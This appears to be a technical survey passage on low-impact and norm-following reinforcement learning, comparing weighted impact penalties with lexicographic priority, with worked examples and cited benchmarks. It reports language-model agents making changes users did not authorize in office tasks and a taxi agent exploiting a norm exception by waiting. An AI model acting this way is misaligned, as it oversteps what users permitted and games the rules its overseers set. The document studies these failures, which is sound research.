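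Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied the idea to language models and let the weight adjust itself. The penalty has the same form as in attainable utility preservation, but scores from several reviewers replace the Q-values, so an action receives a large penalty if the reviewers score it very differently from a safe default. After each action the weight changes by

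η × (loss − target)

where η is a step size, the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, and the target is the rate of harm that the user will accept. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 10%, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.09 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore settles where about one action in ten does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove that some finite penalty weight makes the agent always choose the default, if every other action has a positive penalty and there are finitely many states and actions. This weight is the largest ratio, over all states, of an action's advantage on the task to its penalty. TurnTrout's agent switches to inaction at this weight.

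In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, played a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games with labels for unethical choices. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the available choices for harm, dishonesty and similar faults. The results are averages of ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
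| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets, and a target of 15% removed about 40% of the violations without a visible loss of reward. The rewards have margins of error of 7 to 13 points, so the small lead over the unpenalized agent means little. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the default was whichever option had the fewest violations. This gave the agent a reliable safe choice that few real settings would provide. As with the apology agent, the weight also rises only after harm occurs, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

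Other recent work with language models measures side effects without training agents to avoid them. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects at the evaluation stage. *HarvestBench* (2026) comes close to measuring an exchange rate directly by testing whether an agent will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions do not mention.

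*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the baseline with a list of permissions. In 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, it counts every change that the user did not authorize. Eleven models made such changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In a smaller study of 115 tasks, asking for confirmation reduced these changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points.

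A count of unauthorized changes gives an agent no reason to interfere with events it did not cause or to undo its own work. But someone has to list the permitted changes for each task, and the count gives a stray comment on a ticket the same weight as an email to the wrong customer.

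## When a large enough weight does the work of strict priority

In the gridworlds, an agent trained on a plain sum with a weight of 100 on impact learned the same policies as the lexicographic agent. More generally, in a problem with finitely many states and actions and bounded task values, some weight always makes the sum choose what strict priority would choose. But that weight depends on quantities that are unknown before learning starts, and a threshold can select policies that no weight selects.

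### The weight that reproduces strict priority

A finite problem has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, which assign one fixed action to each state. Each policy has one impact value and one task value from the starting state. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest task values, and g the smallest difference between two unequal impact values. Any weight on impact above D/g gives the same policy as strict priority.

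The proof compares that policy with each rival. No rival has a better impact value. If a rival has the same impact value, the two weighted scores differ only in task value, and the rival's task value is no better. If a rival has a worse impact value, it is worse by at least g, which lowers its weighted score by at least w × g. A better task value can raise that score by at most D, which is less than w × g.

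In the original plant example, the task values run from −20 to 46, so their range, D, is 66. The smallest difference in impact is 2, so any weight above 33 makes the robot wait, as strict priority does. The robot actually starts waiting at a weight of 31. The bound of 33 is slightly too high because it divides the task difference between pushing and waiting by the impact difference between shifting and waiting. A weight this large also leaves the corner dirty, which is the drawback of strict priority.

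*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates a similar result from 2021 for agents with a task reward and an ethical reward. If at least one ethical policy exists, then for some positive weight, every policy that maximizes the weighted sum is "ethical-optimal", meaning it does best on the task among the policies that fully respect the ethical objective. Like the argument above, this result guarantees that such a weight exists but does not give its size.

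### Why nobody knows the weight in advance

BreakableBottles has 240 states and three actions, so it has 3^240 deterministic stationary policies. Before learning, the designer does not know the values of these policies or the smallest gap between those values.

The gap can be tiny when harm happens by chance, because the impact value is then the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent with two bottles had a 0.1% chance of dropping one on each cell, instead of 10%. Carrying both would gain about 8 task points and break a bottle on 0.3% of trips, so a weighted agent would need a weight of almost 2,700 to carry them one at a time. Strict priority with no tolerance would also carry them one at a time, which is the wrong choice by the designer's own score, R*, because that plan scores 36 and carrying both scores 43.8. A weight of 100 is too small to imitate strict priority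 here, so the agent would carry both.

The bound can also be far higher than necessary. Suppose a robot's usual corridor is blocked one day in a hundred. On those days, a shortcut gains 5 points but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing one unit of impact. Averaged over all days, the shortcut adds 0.05 task points and lowers the impact value by 0.0001. If the task values of all plans span 50 points, the bound is 50/0.0001 = 500,000. But any weight above 0.05/0.0001 = 500 stops the robot from taking the shortcut, so the bound is a thousand times higher than needed.

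A weight large enough to match strict priority from the starting state can be too small to match it in other states. In BreakableBottles, a weight of about 21 is enough to make the agent fetch the bottles one at a time. But if exploration leaves the agent at the source with two bottles, TLO^A waits there, while a weighted agent with a weight of 100 walks on. If episodes end after about 1,000 steps, as some of the scores suggest, the weighted agent would wait only if its weight exceeded about 3,850. With no limit on episode length, waiting forever would have an unlimited task penalty, so D would be infinite and no weight would be enough.

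Very large weights also magnify errors. At a weight of 3,850, an error of 0.01 in the estimated impact moves the score by about 38 points, nearly as much as the delivery is worth. For an agent that ranks its objectives in separate tables, small errors near the threshold can change which actions pass, but errors in the impact table do not outweigh the task values of those that do.

### A policy that no weight selects

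A threshold can lead to a policy that no weight would produce, as in the plant example with the scratched floor. Three ways for a robot to deliver a parcel past a flowerbed illustrate why.

| Policy | Impact value | Task value | Score, w = 4 | Score, w = 12 | Score, w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skirt the bed | −0.5 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Cross the bed | −1 | 12 | 8 | 0 | −8 |

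With an impact threshold of −0.5, staying put and skirting the bed tie on impact, so the lexicographic robot skirts the bed, which has the higher task value. For a weighted robot, skirting beats staying put only if 4 − 0.5w > 0, so w must be below 8. It beats crossing only if 4 − 0.5w > 12 − w, so w must be above 16. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the weighted robot never skirts the bed. It crosses the bed at weights below 12 and stays put at weights above 12.

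The weighted sum does not choose this compromise because a mixture of the other two policies does better on average. A robot that tossed a coin each morning, crossing the bed on heads and staying put on tails, would have an average impact of −0.5 and an average task value of 6 instead of 4. Whether the threshold's choice is sensible therefore depends on what the −0.5 represents.

If skirting the bed always bends a few stems, the gardener may well prefer that to a trampled bed every other day, though the average harm doesn't show the difference. If skirting instead has an even chance of trampling the whole bed, flipping a coin between staying put and crossing causes the same harm just as often and earns more. The threshold would then select a worse policy than the coin flip. A weight doesn't select the coin flip either. At w = 12, staying put and crossing tie, so the weighted sum gives the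 robot no reason to choose each on half the days rather than the same one every day.

Neither Doors nor Sokoban contains a compromise of this sort. In both, the desired route loses some task reward but avoids all the impact, so a large enough weight must select it. Counting each open door separately would not have changed much. Leaving two, one or no doors open would have impact values of −2, −1 and 0 and task values of 45, 44 and 43, which lie on a straight line. All three options tie at a weight of 1, and any other weight leaves either both doors open or neither. A threshold of −1 on impact would leave one door open.

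### The unexplained weight in Sokoban

If the corner route in Sokoban has an impact of −1, any weight above 6 should keep the agent from taking it. But a weight of 10 failed in all 100 runs, while a weight of 100 worked in all of them. Smith and colleagues do not explain this.

One possible explanation is the failure to search described earlier, which would occur at any weight below 46 in agents whose tables start at zero. Another explanation is that the impact penalty in Sokoban is smaller than the 1 point in its description. If the penalty were between 0.06 and 0.6, the corner would be the better choice at a weight of 10 and the worse one at 100.

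The other agents' scores help to separate the two explanations. SEBA, which squares the impact, chose the longer route when the impact reward was ten times larger. That route would be its better choice only if the original penalty were at least 0.25. With a penalty between 0.25 and 0.6, the longer route would also score higher under SFELLA's formula at the original scale, yet SFELLA took it in only about 19 of 100 runs. A smaller penalty therefore cannot explain SFELLA's failures, but a failure to search could explain all three agents' results.

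This makes the search explanation more likely, but it is still a guess. Checking the published code should settle the question, because the code sets both the size of the impact reward and the starting values of the tables.

### Turning an order into weights

Some researchers start from a strict order and calculate the weights that enforce it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) did this for agents that must follow norms, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, and a restraining bolt is a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.) They define each norm by what would violate it, and a small automaton monitors the agent's actions and gives a reward of −1 for each violation. The designer supplies only the norms' order of importance, and the task ranks below them all.

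The calculation has three steps:

1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are best for at least one set of positive weights, with the weight on the task fixed at 1.
2. The designer's order picks out the desired policy from this set.
3. A linear program, which minimizes a sum subject to linear inequalities, finds the smallest weights under which the desired policy scores higher than every other policy in the set.

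Neufeld and colleagues prove that every policy optimal under these weights respects the order, so the agent can learn with ordinary Q-learning on the weighted sum. They adapted the linear program from *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023).

The test world is a map on which a merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market. The top norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the next is to stay out of dangerous areas, where bandits attack. The merchant cannot reach the market without crossing one dangerous area, so the norms conflict. When given only the norm about danger, the agent circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms ranked in that order, it crossed the unavoidable dangerous area but avoided another, although the route through it offered more resources.

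The calculated weights were 15.5 for reaching the market on time and 57.5 for avoiding danger, so the less important norm received almost four times the weight. This is probably because the task reward already draws the merchant to the market, so the more important norm needs to add only a little. The penalty for danger has to outweigh the resources on the forbidden route. Because a weight is an exchange rate between two quantities, a designer who set the weights in order of importance could easily get this case wrong.

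Calculating the weights for these two norms took about two and a half hours on one processor core and used up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the set of policies in the first step is as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The method also has to find the desired policy before it can calculate the weights that lead an agent to learn it. Neufeld and colleagues say the preprocessing takes a lot of computation and want methods that need less.

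Separate tables do make later changes easier. In another test, the researchers forbade the agent to cut wood, with a weight of 88.1. At step 15, they added permission to cut wood if the agent had none, with a weight of −88.1 to cancel the penalty. The agent left the first tree alone, cut the second and then obeyed the ban again. Suspending a norm may mean solving the linear program again, but not repeating the long first stage.

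A value system can also rank the task above some of the other objectives. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) applies multi-objective learning and linear programming to a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle has three values: safety, comfort and achievement, its own objective. It learned different behavior when the order of the values changed. The paper also measures how the burden of guaranteeing alignment changes as the number of values increases.

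Without such a calculation, a designer with many ranked objectives has to rely on the bound, and the weights grow exponentially with the number of objectives. If every objective spans 50 points in whole steps and the task has a weight of 1, each norm needs 51 times the weight of the objective ranked just below it. The lowest norm then needs a weight of 51, the next needs 2,601, and the tenth needs about 10^17. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so once a violation of the top norm is unavoidable, a difference of one task point is lost to rounding. An agent that keeps its objectives in separate tables avoids this problem.

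### Agents that keep the order

Strict priority still requires knowing the gap in safety value between actions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse et al.) lets the agent treat near-ties as ties, because two equally safe actions will rarely have exactly equal estimates. Without this tolerance, the agent would choose between them based on tiny errors in the safety table and would rarely use the task table.

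Their main convergence proof requires the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in the same state. They note that this limit generally cannot be known in advance. A designer who uses a weight instead of an order has to account for the same difference, by making the weight large enough.

The lexicographic order has a weaker guarantee that does not depend on the gap. With any tolerance τ, the long-run loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), the same relation that links a slack to its per-action tolerance. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 limits the loss to 1. With γ = 1, as in the low-impact gridworlds, the formula gives no finite bound.

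Skalse and colleagues also compared lexicographic agents with agents that maximize reward while keeping a penalty within limits. One test used a large gridworld with a goal and several unsafe squares. Each step had a 10% chance of moving the agent in a random direction, so an agent near an unsafe square could never be sure of avoiding it.

| Agent | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, learns Q-values with a neural network | Best | None |
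| Lexicographic, adjusts its policy directly (two versions) | Good | Highest |
| Limits the size of rare large penalties | Good | Fairly high |
| Limits the average penalty | Good | Low |
| Keeps all rewards within a chosen region | Low | Low |

The agent that learned Q-values behaved much as TLO^A does when it carries two breakable bottles, though perhaps for a different reason. The two agents that adjusted their policies directly used the same priority order and earned the most reward, so the learning method mattered as much as the order.

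In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every agent collided about as often as one that acted at random, but the lexicographic agents still increased their reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because an agent that cannot improve its first objective moves on to the second, though for a real car stopping would be better. They recommend the approach for designers who want an agent to be as safe as possible but do not know how safe it can be, because setting a limit on the penalty requires them to choose that level of safety.

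*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, applies a strict order directly, ranking expected norm violations above reward. An alternative to the strict rule allows some slack on violations, which Alcaraz calls a tolerance margin.

His example has three actions with violation values of 0, −1 and −0.2 and reward values of 10, 20 and 15. The strict rule picks the action with no violations, but with a tolerance of 0.3 it picks the one with a reward of 15. A weighted sum also picks that action for any weight on violations between 6.25 and 25, so the example shows that strict priority is rigid but not that a weighted sum is inadequate.

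Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance to a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. Under this rule, adding a useless action can change which action the agent picks. With a tolerance of 10%, the agent in the example accepts violation values down to −0.1 and picks the harmless action. Adding a fourth action with a violation value of −10 and no reward widens the tolerance to 1, and the agent then picks the action with a violation value of −1.

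The thesis tests both rules on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, with some exceptions. On a map where a small piece of pavement offered a shortcut, the agent with a tolerance of 1 took the shortcut, committing one violation and earning more reward than the strict agent, which did not take it. The tolerance applies to each action, so the tolerant agent stopped at one violation partly because of the map. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Alcaraz used, the general bound would allow a loss of up to 100 violations, more than the 60 steps in an episode.

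In another version, where waiting without a passenger lost no points, both agents earned the highest possible reward without any violations by waiting until evening, when a taxi carrying a passenger counts as late and may exceed the speed limit. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A stricter order or a larger weight would not prevent it, because waiting for the exception violates no norm.
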